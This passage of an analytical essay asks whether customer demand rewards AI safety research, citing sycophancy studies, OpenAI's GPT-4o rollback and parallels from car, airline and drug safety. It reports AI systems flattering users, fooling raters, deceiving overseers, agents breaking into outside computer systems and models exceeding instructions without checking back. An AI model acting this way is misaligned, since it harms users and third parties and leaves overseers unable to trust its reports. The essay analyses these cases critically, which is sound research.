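The method also compares finished models with one another rather than testing what a technique does to one model. InstructGPT showed that preference training could change how much people liked a model's answers independently of what the model could do. Almost every chatbot on sale by 2024 had received such training, so most of the remaining difference among them came from capability. MT-Bench can therefore be a poor measure of progress in safety even though the training it rewards once made a large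 difference.

The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. When model sizes range from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, the larger models will do better on almost any test that requires knowledge. The correlations could be much weaker among the few best models from competing labs.

None of this shows why anyone chose a benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: people assume that work from a well-known safety team must be about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants from funders who care about safety. None of these causes involves a customer. The second fits the explanation based on reputation, and the third could produce safetywashing even at a university with nothing to sell.

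### Idealists and dual-use work

Commercial incentives could affect which topics researchers choose even if no manager gives an order. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a LessWrong post, compares safety researchers with the scientists of the Apollo programme. The space race took up 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak. The post links this spending to the fact that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists could believe they were exploring space while the government was paying for missile technology. Similarly, people who want to prevent a catastrophe may work on interpretability or on making models obedient, and the labs may then use their results to build stronger products. The post advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

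Its main example is Hyena, a language model design meant to process long texts with less computation, whose developers drew partly on tests from interpretability research. One commenter did not think interpretability had yet led to any major capabilities advance that would not have happened otherwise, and doubted that designs like Hyena were much good. Another replied that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had shaped how many people think about neural networks, which probably improved their other work too. But such widespread benefits give any one company little reason to pay for the research, since its competitors also benefit.

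The most useful reply accepted much of the worry. Its writer was sympathetic to the view that a large share of "alignment" or "safety" work at companies is done for commercial reasons and has a negligible effect on the risk of AI taking over. But the writer doubted that direct commercial usefulness explained much of the funding for interpretability. The writer also guessed that it explained the funding for less than half of the staff whose stated aim is to prevent a takeover. Companies might fund the rest to satisfy employees and recruits who care about safety, or to reduce the burden of regulation.

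The guess is only an informed opinion, because it rests on personal experience that the writer declined to describe. It also covers only people who mainly claim to be preventing a takeover. This excludes staff who build filters for ChatGPT, whose funding probably has a much higher commercial share. Still, the guess agrees with Dario Amodei's account of Anthropic's early interpretability research.

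Commenters also offered less sinister reasons for interpretability's popularity. Its projects have clear boundaries and give quick feedback, while many other alignment problems are vague and discouraging. It is also easier to explain to academics new to alignment. One commenter thought the main commercial influence was on careers, because young researchers who do interpretability learn skills that well-paid engineering jobs require. The post's author conceded that accessibility might be the main cause. If so, some safety topics grew because people could make progress on them, much as academics took up preference training when it became cheap.

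The space race analogy has weaknesses. A commenter pointed out that less than half of Apollo's budget went to launch vehicles, and that NASA often adapted existing military rockets instead of developing new ones for the military. Another thought the government's main aim was to impress neutral countries. If so, the space race is more like safety research that a company funds to improve its reputation than research whose results it expects to sell.

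### Replacement or addition

Saleable safety work can grow in two ways that have very different consequences. It may take people and money from other safety research, which economists call crowding out, or it may come on top of research that would have happened anyway. A simple measure is

crowding-out rate = (other safety work expected without the demand − other safety work actually done) / extra saleable work

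Headcounts alone cannot show whether saleable safety work displaced long-term research. A hypothetical lab has 10 people on saleable safety work and 20 on long-term research. Its product succeeds, and a few years later it has 60 and 25. If the long-term group would have grown to 30 without that success, the 50 extra saleable posts displaced 5 long-term ones, a displacement rate of 10%. If the group would have stayed at 20, the rate is −10%, because the product's success helped to pay for long-term research as well.

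Percentages are even more misleading. Agent foundations fell from 18% of conference safety papers to 1%, but the total grew so much over the same years that its count rose from about 6 papers to about 13. The field may therefore have doubled. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of its leading supporters, moved away from it in 2024 because the institute had become pessimistic about getting results in time. That decision had nothing to do with customers, though in a chart of topics it would look the same as a shift driven by demand.

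Labs also account for only a small part of published safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, covers about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, which makes at most 232 papers, or a tenth of the total. The organisations that led the most papers were MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, with 48, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46. Even if the three labs had studied only saleable topics, most published safety research would have come from people they did not employ.

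Outside funders can also support research that the labs leave out, and Delaney and colleagues wrote their paper partly to help them do so. A British government agency had already committed £59 million to AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, a form of safety by design. If the labs pay for human feedback research, donors can spend more on topics with no commercial demand.

Saleable work could crowd out other research through hiring even while every budget grows, because people are harder to replace than money. A researcher who spends a week improving a chatbot's answers cannot spend that week on model organisms, and Google DeepMind's long-term team considered people its scarcest resource. But part of interpretability's appeal is that it draws in engineers and academics who would not otherwise have worked on safety. Google DeepMind's long-term team also nearly doubled after ChatGPT's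 release while the company ran a separate team for its products, so the product work there seems to have added to long-term research rather than replaced it.

The best evidence that saleable work replaced other safety research comes from the study of harms to the public from models already in use. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies paid less attention to bias as their work on alignment and testing accelerated, and that universities were left to do most of the research on bias. OpenAI had published research on the misuse of its models and the social effects of releasing them, but later shifted towards existential risks and profitable uses. Both interests could have drawn researchers away, so customer demand may explain only part of the displacement.

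## Where customers' wishes and safety part

Customers' influence over research topics would matter less if most safety problems eventually hurt customers. Some optimists expect this. They think safer methods will often also be more profitable, and that businesses will refuse to buy AI agents that lie or exceed their authority.

### Methods that are safer and sell better

Supporters of this view call an investment an *alignment windfall* if a company expects it both to help align very powerful AI and to raise profits within a year. Their usual example is RLHF. Another is Elicit's research assistant, which splits a question into small steps so that the process behind an answer is easier to check. Its users stake their reputations on what they publish and need answers that do more than sound plausible, so making the AI easier to supervise also gives them a reason to buy it. Companies can pursue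 only the windfalls they know about, so a researcher who finds and publicises a new one might improve safety without asking anyone to accept a loss.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong post from the company AE Studio, describes a more ambitious version in which, at best, a technique would prevent a catastrophe and also improve models so much that every competitor had to use it. The post accepts that RLHF falls well short of this, but notes that post-training made GPT-4 both more useful and better aligned, even though OpenAI had measured an alignment tax on some academic tests with InstructGPT. It also cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did four times better on a jailbreak-resistance test. The post credits this to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, though a commenter noted that OpenAI had not confirmed training o1 that way.

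Another commenter objected that post-training teaches two different things. Teaching a model to answer questions makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, while teaching it to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and slightly less useful. The total alignment tax can be negative even though the refusals reduce usefulness, and a developer interested only in sales could keep the first kind of teaching and skimp on the second. This makes RLHF a weaker precedent for better windfalls in future, but doesn't rule them out.

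The argument about agents is more convincing. A chatbot company can profit from keeping people entertained, but a business that lets an agent pay its invoices wants correct payments and an honest account of what the agent did. If most of the money in AI comes from office work of this kind, research on deception becomes quality control. An AI company might still earn more by spending its deception research budget on a cheaper or more capable model. Optimists reply that developers have already worked so hard on performance that alignment may now be easier to improve.

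### Appearing to do what the customer wants

Akash, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2023 article, agreed that companies would spend heavily to avoid another embarrassment like the Bing chatbot. But Akash expected commercial incentives to produce systems that appear to do what users want, not necessarily systems that actually do it and keep doing it as they become more powerful.

Customers can only choose between products on differences they can detect. Suppose two agents book the right flights for a manager, but one asks for the dates and the other finds them by reading the manager's private email without saying so. The second agent may even get better reviews because it asked fewer questions.

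One reply was that the governments and public pressure Aschenbrenner relied on might lead to tests that an ordinary customer could not run. This is a reasonable defence of his forecast, but it implies that customers alone would not be enough.

### How human ratings reward agreement

The best-studied case where customers' wishes and safety differ is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the researchers answered a response with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

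All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted the formula

P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight people seem to give that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed the probability that an answer would be chosen by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

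Reinforcement learning can magnify a small preference like this. Suppose that raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards then differ by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. From the formula for the best possible model under RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the other by

e^(0.24/β)

where β is again the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about elevenfold. With InstructGPT's 0.02, they rise by a factor of roughly 160,000. Real training stops far short of this, and raters reward other qualities too, so the result in practice is more mixed. While Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, two kinds of sycophancy increased, but they were already present when that stage began.

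Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe, because the researchers had selected each false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, and someone who did would probably find the flattering answer even more appealing.

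### What people like and what helps them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal advice, where few questions have an answer to look up. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum. Forum members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

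In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic version were about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A manager who looked only at these ratings would choose the version that gave worse advice. The experiment measured intentions after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether people would keep paying for flattery.

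Some users object to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, quotes people who found its praise annoying and no longer trusted its judgement. Only about 1.3% of the discussions raised this loss of trust, and other users valued the validation as emotional support. Some harm may also take time to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect in its title develops over time. Users might easily blame their friends for it rather than the chatbot.

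Newer evidence suggests that human ratings are only part of the cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished justified agreement, where the user is right, from unjustified agreement. They then measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in three datasets of human comparisons.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
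|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are small overall and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. There is one large exception in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Community Alignment, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a market because real users vote for the answer they like. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values. A company can therefore reduce the problem by changing whom it asks and how, but first it has to decide that its users' immediate preferences are a poor guide.

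Personalisation had a larger effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a profile of the user directly before the question, unjustified agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Customers might reasonably want a personalised assistant, but most would be unable to tell that it had become less likely to correct them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally released a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. It had made several changes to the model's training, including rewarding the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

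OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's managers chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts and released the update.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

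OpenAI corrected a bad product within days, which is a reason for optimism. But users in the trial had approved it, and the trial was the company's most direct measure of what customers wanted. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over this kind of behaviour even when user trials look good, which would mean protecting customers by overruling their first reactions. The flattery was also unusually crude, and the milder kind that Cheng and colleagues found in many models is much easier to miss.

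### Faults that the answers do not reveal

Users can at least read a sycophantic answer, but other faults can escape anyone who judges a model by its outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists several. In one experiment it describes, people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

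Better raters only partly solve this problem. Even with unlimited time, people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Programmers also missed security flaws in code written with an AI assistant's help. Casper and colleagues call such limits fundamental, meaning that improving RLHF could not fully remove them.

Comparisons also favour answers that are usually good over answers that are good on average. For example, a careless way of writing code might save a customer $10 in 99 cases out of 100 and cause a $10,000 loss in the other. Its average result is

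0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $10,000 = −$90.10

A careful method that neither saves nor loses anything is clearly better than the careless one. But if raters judge each case by its result, they will prefer the careless method in 99% of comparisons, or in all of them if they overlook its flaw.

Two other fundamental problems concern what a model has learned to pursue. A model may learn a goal that happened to match the intended one during training, then pursue it competently when circumstances change. It may also gain from influencing the people it talks to. Casper and colleagues suggest that a question-answering model could learn to steer users away from difficult topics because its answers on them earn less approval. In both cases, a customer would see a series of satisfactory answers.

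Customers will eventually notice some of these faults. A security flaw in a company's software becomes obvious when someone exploits it, and the company may then pay for a more careful model. But customers choosing among today's products can't observe a dangerous goal that appears only in a much more powerful system.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Misbehavior by OpenAI's agents provided new evidence for both sides in 2026. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Cross's *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (2026) reported that two of OpenAI's test models had breached the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face and that agents had also accessed American and Australian government systems.

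Most of the direct harm in these break-ins fell on outsiders. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that an agent breached an Australian health insurance portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but a customer choosing an agent in July could not have taken the breach into account.

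On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model was also willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

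OpenAI gave up an attractive product because the model did not stay within its instructions or report honestly on its work. Business customers would object to these faults, so the decision supports the optimists. But OpenAI found the problems in its own alignment tests before any customer could complain, and a customer might have noticed only that the model finished more tasks. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution, since it was already answering for the earlier incidents.

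OpenAI's commercial loss from the decision was probably closer to a delay than to the loss of a whole generation of models. The company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, which it had launched earlier that month, and Mowshowitz reported the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only people who had not bought it.

### What buyers and investors are told

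No public survey seems to cover whether business buyers chose a model because it was safer. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* lists reliability and security among the subjects under intense scrutiny in the AI platform market. Security also drew Salesforce's customers to Claude. Reliability and security mostly protect the buyer's own data and operations.

A more useful survey would offer buyers models that differed in price, accuracy and the rate of unauthorised actions, and calculate how much extra they would pay for a lower rate. It would then repeat the exercise for unauthorised actions that harmed only outsiders. If buyers paid nearly as much in the second case, the optimists would be right that commercial demand rewards protecting outsiders as well as improving the product for buyers.

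Anthropic's sales staff present safety as an asset, but its plan for selling shares allows for the possibility that safety will reduce sales. Fortune (2026) described the plan in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, after the company's public filing on October 26. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock elects most of the board. The founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders would therefore have almost no power to stop the company from giving up sales for safety.

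If safety were always profitable, shareholders would support it out of self-interest, and Anthropic would have less need to protect it from them. But founders also like to keep control for ordinary reasons, as the comparison with Zuckerberg suggests, so the share structure is only modest evidence that Anthropic expects safety and profit to conflict.

Companies that sell shares must also warn investors about what could lose them money. A month before the filing, The State of AI, a website covering the industry, predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability. These are the ways a disaster would affect the company's accounts. Harm to other people that never led to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales would not appear in them.

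### Which failures a buyer would pay to prevent

Buyers have a strong reason to pay for a fix when they notice the failure in time to choose another product and bear the cost of the failure themselves. The table applies these conditions to five examples. The last column is a rough judgement of how much customers would spend on research without legal pressure.

| Failure | Does the buyer see it? | In time? | Who bears the cost? | Customer demand for a fix |
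|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents a fact in a business report | Usually, if someone checks | Often | Mostly the buyer | Strong |
| An agent deletes the buyer's files without permission | Yes | After the first loss | Mostly the buyer | Strong |
| A chatbot flatters a user during a family quarrel | Seldom | Rarely | The user and the relatives | Weak, and sometimes negative |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers | Only if someone examines its actions | Rarely | Mostly the other company | Weak |
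| A model causes a catastrophe | Not beforehand | No | Mostly people who never bought it | Almost none |

The weaknesses multiply. If a failure has probability p and would cause total damage L, a complete fix is worth p × L to everyone together. If the buyer bears a share b of the damage and has a probability v of recognising the safer product, the amount a seller can expect to earn from the fix is only about

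p × L × b × v

Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage. Removing that risk is worth $10,000. If the buyer would bear 5% of the damage, removing the risk is worth $500 to them, and if they have a 40% chance of recognising the safer agent, the seller can expect to earn about $200 by offering it. Research that removed the risk at a cost of $1,000 per customer would be well worth doing, but customers would not pay enough to cover it.

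Better testing could raise v, for example if an independent laboratory published how often each agent exceeded its instructions. Lawmakers could use legal liability to raise the share of the damage that the buyer or the developer has to pay, as they have tried to do in other industries. Liability works less well for the last row of the table, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds that amount, a disaster ten times worse would cost the company no more.

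## Safety research in cars, aircraft and medicines

Long before AI, lawmakers had to decide how far they could rely on customers to demand safety. Cars, aircraft and medicines can kill the people who pay for them. Buyers in these industries therefore had a stronger motive to demand safety than most AI buyers do, but they still paid for only some of it.

### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Car buyers funded little of the early research on how people survive crashes. Hugh DeHaven began this work at Cornell University in the 1940s with data from aircraft accidents, as Ronan recounts in *Seat Belts* (1979), a history for the US road safety agency. An insurer and a belt manufacturer asked Cornell to study car crashes in 1951, and military medical authorities sponsored the larger project that followed. The military cared because car crashes put more men in US Air Force hospitals than anything else.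 DeHaven's team found that people thrown from a car were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury, although many drivers had believed that being thrown clear would save them.

Ford used this research in its 1956 models. Stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel were standard, and customers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. The company raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it for safety. A few months later, with Chevrolet ahead in sales, Ford's managers told the publicity department to go back to promoting styling and horsepower.

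Many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford museum's entry on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* (1955), also says that promoting safety did not increase car sales. Ronan disagrees, and has good evidence from orders for optional extras. According to Ford, 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts (another source says 11.2%). By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. The buckle manufacturers, which had mainly served the aircraft market, were used to supplying about 50 a month, and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

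The sales figures are less clear. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, but its factory sales fell by 25.5%. Ronan compares this with a fall of 26.6% for the whole industry, but his production totals imply an industry decline of only about 15%. The campaign probably had no large effect on Ford's sales in either direction. Seat belts sold well for a new option, though six out of seven buyers did not buy them.

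Ford chose not to make belts standard, estimating that this would cost more than $37.5 million a year for a device most people did not yet want. Ronan also repeats a claim by the campaigner Ralph Nader that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop, because talk of collisions put people off driving. General Motors had opposed belts but began offering them soon after Ford did, so competition could spread a safety feature even to an unwilling company.

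Competition did much less to improve the quality of seat belts. When the testing organisation Consumers Union tried 39 brands in 1956, 26 failed, including belts that carmakers sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. A buyer could see whether a car had belts but not whether the buckle would hold in a crash. The carmakers' trade association had recently helped block work on a common standard.

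### From Volvo's belt to the airbag

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which crosses both the chest and the lap. Its designer, Nils Bohlin, had previously worked on aircraft ejector seats. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent, much as OpenAI and DeepMind later published their work on human feedback. Volvo gave up some of its competitive advantage by doing so, but it gained a lasting reputation for safety, which has helped it sell cars.

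Most American cars got such belts only after Congress passed a safety law in 1966 that let the government set standards for new vehicles. Even then, according to *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981), under 20% of occupants wore belts, despite strong evidence that they prevented deaths. NHTSA, the road safety agency, estimates that technologies linked to its standards added an average of $2,428 to the cost of a 2019 car. That figure includes features manufacturers fitted voluntarily before a standard took effect, so it overstates the cost the law alone imposed on buyers.

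Airbags are a better test of demand because economists have estimated what buyers would pay for them. General Motors sold some in the mid-1970s for $235 to $315 and then stopped. According to *Passive Restraint Systems*, the US transportation secretary estimated that airbags in every car would probably save more than 12,000 lives a year, and later estimates for such devices were 6,000 to 9,000. But airbags stayed rare until a federal rule took full effect with the 1990 models, as Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012) show in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*.

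Research seems to have risen and fallen with regulation too. The US patent office issued 871 airbag patents before 1980, while carmakers were expecting a federal requirement, but only 270 in the 1980s, after the government temporarily withdrew it. It issued 1,393 in the first half of the 1990s and about 3,500 in the second half. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, and some of these may be counted in more than one category.

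Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argued that carmakers offered airbags because customers would pay for them. They estimated that the average buyer would pay $331 for a driver's airbag in a 1991 model and $512 in a 1994 one. They attributed the increase to news coverage and to friends' experience of airbags in crashes. Rohlfs and colleagues also report a rise in surveys, where the share of consumers who said they would pay an extra $500 for airbags went from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992.

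Regulation and consumer demand may each partly explain the spread of airbags. The 1990 rule allowed automatic seat belts instead of airbags, but consumers strongly preferred airbags. Chrysler, the first carmaker to fit them across its range, said regulation was its main reason. The law made carmakers provide some form of protection, and customers influenced which form the carmakers chose. Buyers were also better informed each year because they could learn from the previous year's crashes.

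Averages also don't show that some people did not want the product. Rohlfs and colleagues compared the prices of used cars built just before and just after each model got airbags. In 1991, when only the keenest buyers could get one, a driver's airbag added $2,000 to $8,000 to the price, in 2010 dollars. The premium fell as airbags spread to other buyers' cars, and by the early 2000s it was negative. The estimates are imprecise, but a sizeable minority seem to have distrusted airbags, which reports in 1996 and 1997 had described as a danger to small children and short drivers.

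Researchers also dispute how much safety these buyers got. Rohlfs and colleagues estimated that a driver's airbag prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles. In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, but that neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers drove faster because they had the extra protection. People who trust a more reliable AI model might similarly check its work less often.

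### What crash tests taught carmakers

The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s so that buyers could compare cars. Brookings' *Government Failure* (2006), a sceptical review of regulation, cites a 1992 study which found that buyers paid little attention to the results. The same study found that the results were poor predictors of a vehicle's real safety, so buyers may have been sensible to ignore them.

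Later ratings from American insurers had more influence on car design, but they led some carmakers to protect drivers better than front passengers. In 2012 the insurers' research institute began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Carmakers strengthened their vehicles and the ratings improved. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings for driver protection. Only one protected the passenger equally well. Published scores can help customers' demand for safety influence design, but manufacturers then work on whatever the scores measure. AI developers can do the same with safety benchmarks.

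Demand from car buyers has done least to protect people outside the car. European rules on protecting pedestrians in collisions date from the 2000s, and the US agency did not propose a comparable standard until 2024. Car buyers pay for their own protection, so the analogy with AI is weakest for harms to third parties, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. Cars also crash often enough for researchers to learn from thousands of similar accidents, while AI companies may replace a model before anyone has much evidence about its rarer failures.

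### Why airlines do not advertise safety

Airlines compete on fares, schedules and legroom but hardly ever on safety. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, explains why with a simple model. Let S be the probability that a flight does not crash, e(S) the cost of prevention per flight, and D the airline's own loss if it does crash. The expected cost of safety per flight is then

e(S) + (1 − S) × D

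This is lowest where e′(S) = D, so the airline keeps spending on safety until a small further gain costs as much as the crash losses it would avoid. D includes the wrecked aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost business. An airline would therefore buy some safety even if passengers knew nothing about it. It would buy more than this only if passengers noticed the difference and paid for it.

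Flying is now so safe that passengers have little left to buy. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that a passenger's risk of dying on an American domestic jet was about one in 7.4 million flights from 1979 to 1986. Suppose that a passenger values avoiding their own death at $10 million, which is within the range Rohlfs and colleagues estimated for the median car buyer. Removing the whole risk would then be worth

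$10,000,000 / 7,400,000 ≈ $1.35 per flight

Real passengers might pay more, because people dread plane crashes much more than most other risks. But crashes are too rare for them to tell which of two ordinary airlines is safer. Savage adds that advertising a low crash rate might frighten customers away from flying. General Motors reportedly made a similar complaint about Ford. AI companies have been much more willing to discuss the dangers of their own technology.

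### How passengers and investors react to crashes

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated how many passengers an airline loses after a fatal crash. They found little or no effect before 1978, when the US government stopped controlling fares and routes. For 13 later crashes, the loss over four months was 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, although the estimate was barely statistically significant. The airline's shares fell about 1.3% on the first trading day after a crash, an average loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. This loss was very small compared with the total harm a crash does.

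The two results do not fit together well because, as Rose points out, the lost traffic implies more than $100 million in lost revenue, far more than the fall in share value. With so few crashes, neither figure is reliable. Another study in her review looked at 34 crashes caused by pilot error and found that share prices fell by about 2.3% over two days. Higher insurance premiums could explain a third to a half of that fall. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, thought that share prices moved because investors treat airline stocks as short-term investments, and that these falls gave airlines no direct motive to become safer.

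Passengers avoided the DC-10 only briefly after one crashed at Sioux City in 1989. About one in three travellers who would have booked a DC-10 in the next two weeks avoided it, but within eight weeks bookings were within 10% of their earlier level. After another DC-10 crash in 1979, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its share value within days, and a further 10% when the regulator grounded the fleet. Rose suspected that investors in 1979 feared the regulator more than the loss of the company's reputation.

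Regulation also improved safety more directly. In 1978 the regulator tightened its rules on training, maintenance and equipment for small commuter airlines. Their rate of passenger deaths fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and most of the drop came from accidents that such rules could affect. Concern for customers or reputation can sometimes have the same effect. One group of commuter airlines that flew under a major carrier's brand had already matched the safety record of the big jets.

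### Shared accident investigation

Airlines learn from one another's crashes because outside investigators examine them. In the United States, an independent board investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Courts cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. NASA has also collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976.

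Airlines have a commercial reason to accept this. Savage cites a study of Taiwanese crashes that found the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months, while demand for its rivals also fell by about 5%. If passengers blame the whole industry, every airline gains when a competitor avoids a crash. AI companies could have a similar shared interest, particularly if one company's accident brings stricter rules for all of them. But OpenAI gave its own account when it published its cases of misbehaving agents, whereas airlines don't write the official reports on their crashes.

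### The Boeing 737 MAX warning

Airlines can miss dangers in the aircraft they buy, even with the help of expert engineers, which might be expected to make them better than passengers at demanding safety. One example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its software could push the nose down on the basis of one sensor's reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. The aircraft had two such sensors, and a warning was supposed to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed.

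Boeing meant the warning to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional indicator showing the sensors' readings, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and decided to correct it in a later update, but did not tell the airlines or the regulator until after the first of two crashes, in October 2018. The crashes killed 346 people, and the warning did not work on either aircraft. It might not have prevented the crashes, and Boeing maintained that pilots did not need it to fly safely.

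The airlines thought they already had the warning, so they had not knowingly refused to pay for it. They also had little idea how much a faulty sensor mattered, because Boeing had left the nose-down software out of the pilots' manual. A business that buys an AI agent has the same problem if it is unaware of a dangerous behaviour that the developer knows about.

Regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, which cost Boeing around $20 billion. That loss is a much stronger incentive than the passenger reactions Borenstein and Zimmerman measured. It depended on the fact that a crash is impossible to overlook, destroys the airline's own property and kills its own staff and customers. AI failures often lack these features. For example, an AI agent can break into an outsider's computers without anyone noticing for months, and without costing its developer anything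 at the time.

### Proof that medicines work

Patients often cannot tell whether a medicine works, because many illnesses improve or get worse without treatment. Before 1962 American drug companies had to show that a new medicine was safe, but not that it was effective. Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. An American official had kept thalidomide off the market under the existing safety rules, so the disaster was not an obvious reason to require that proof.

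The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he thought patients lost more from the missing medicines than they gained from protection against useless ones. He believed that even without the law, doctors would soon have stopped prescribing drugs that didn't work. Brookings cites later work with similar conclusions. Drugs reached American patients several years later than British ones, and the delay was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases in the 1970s and 1980s.

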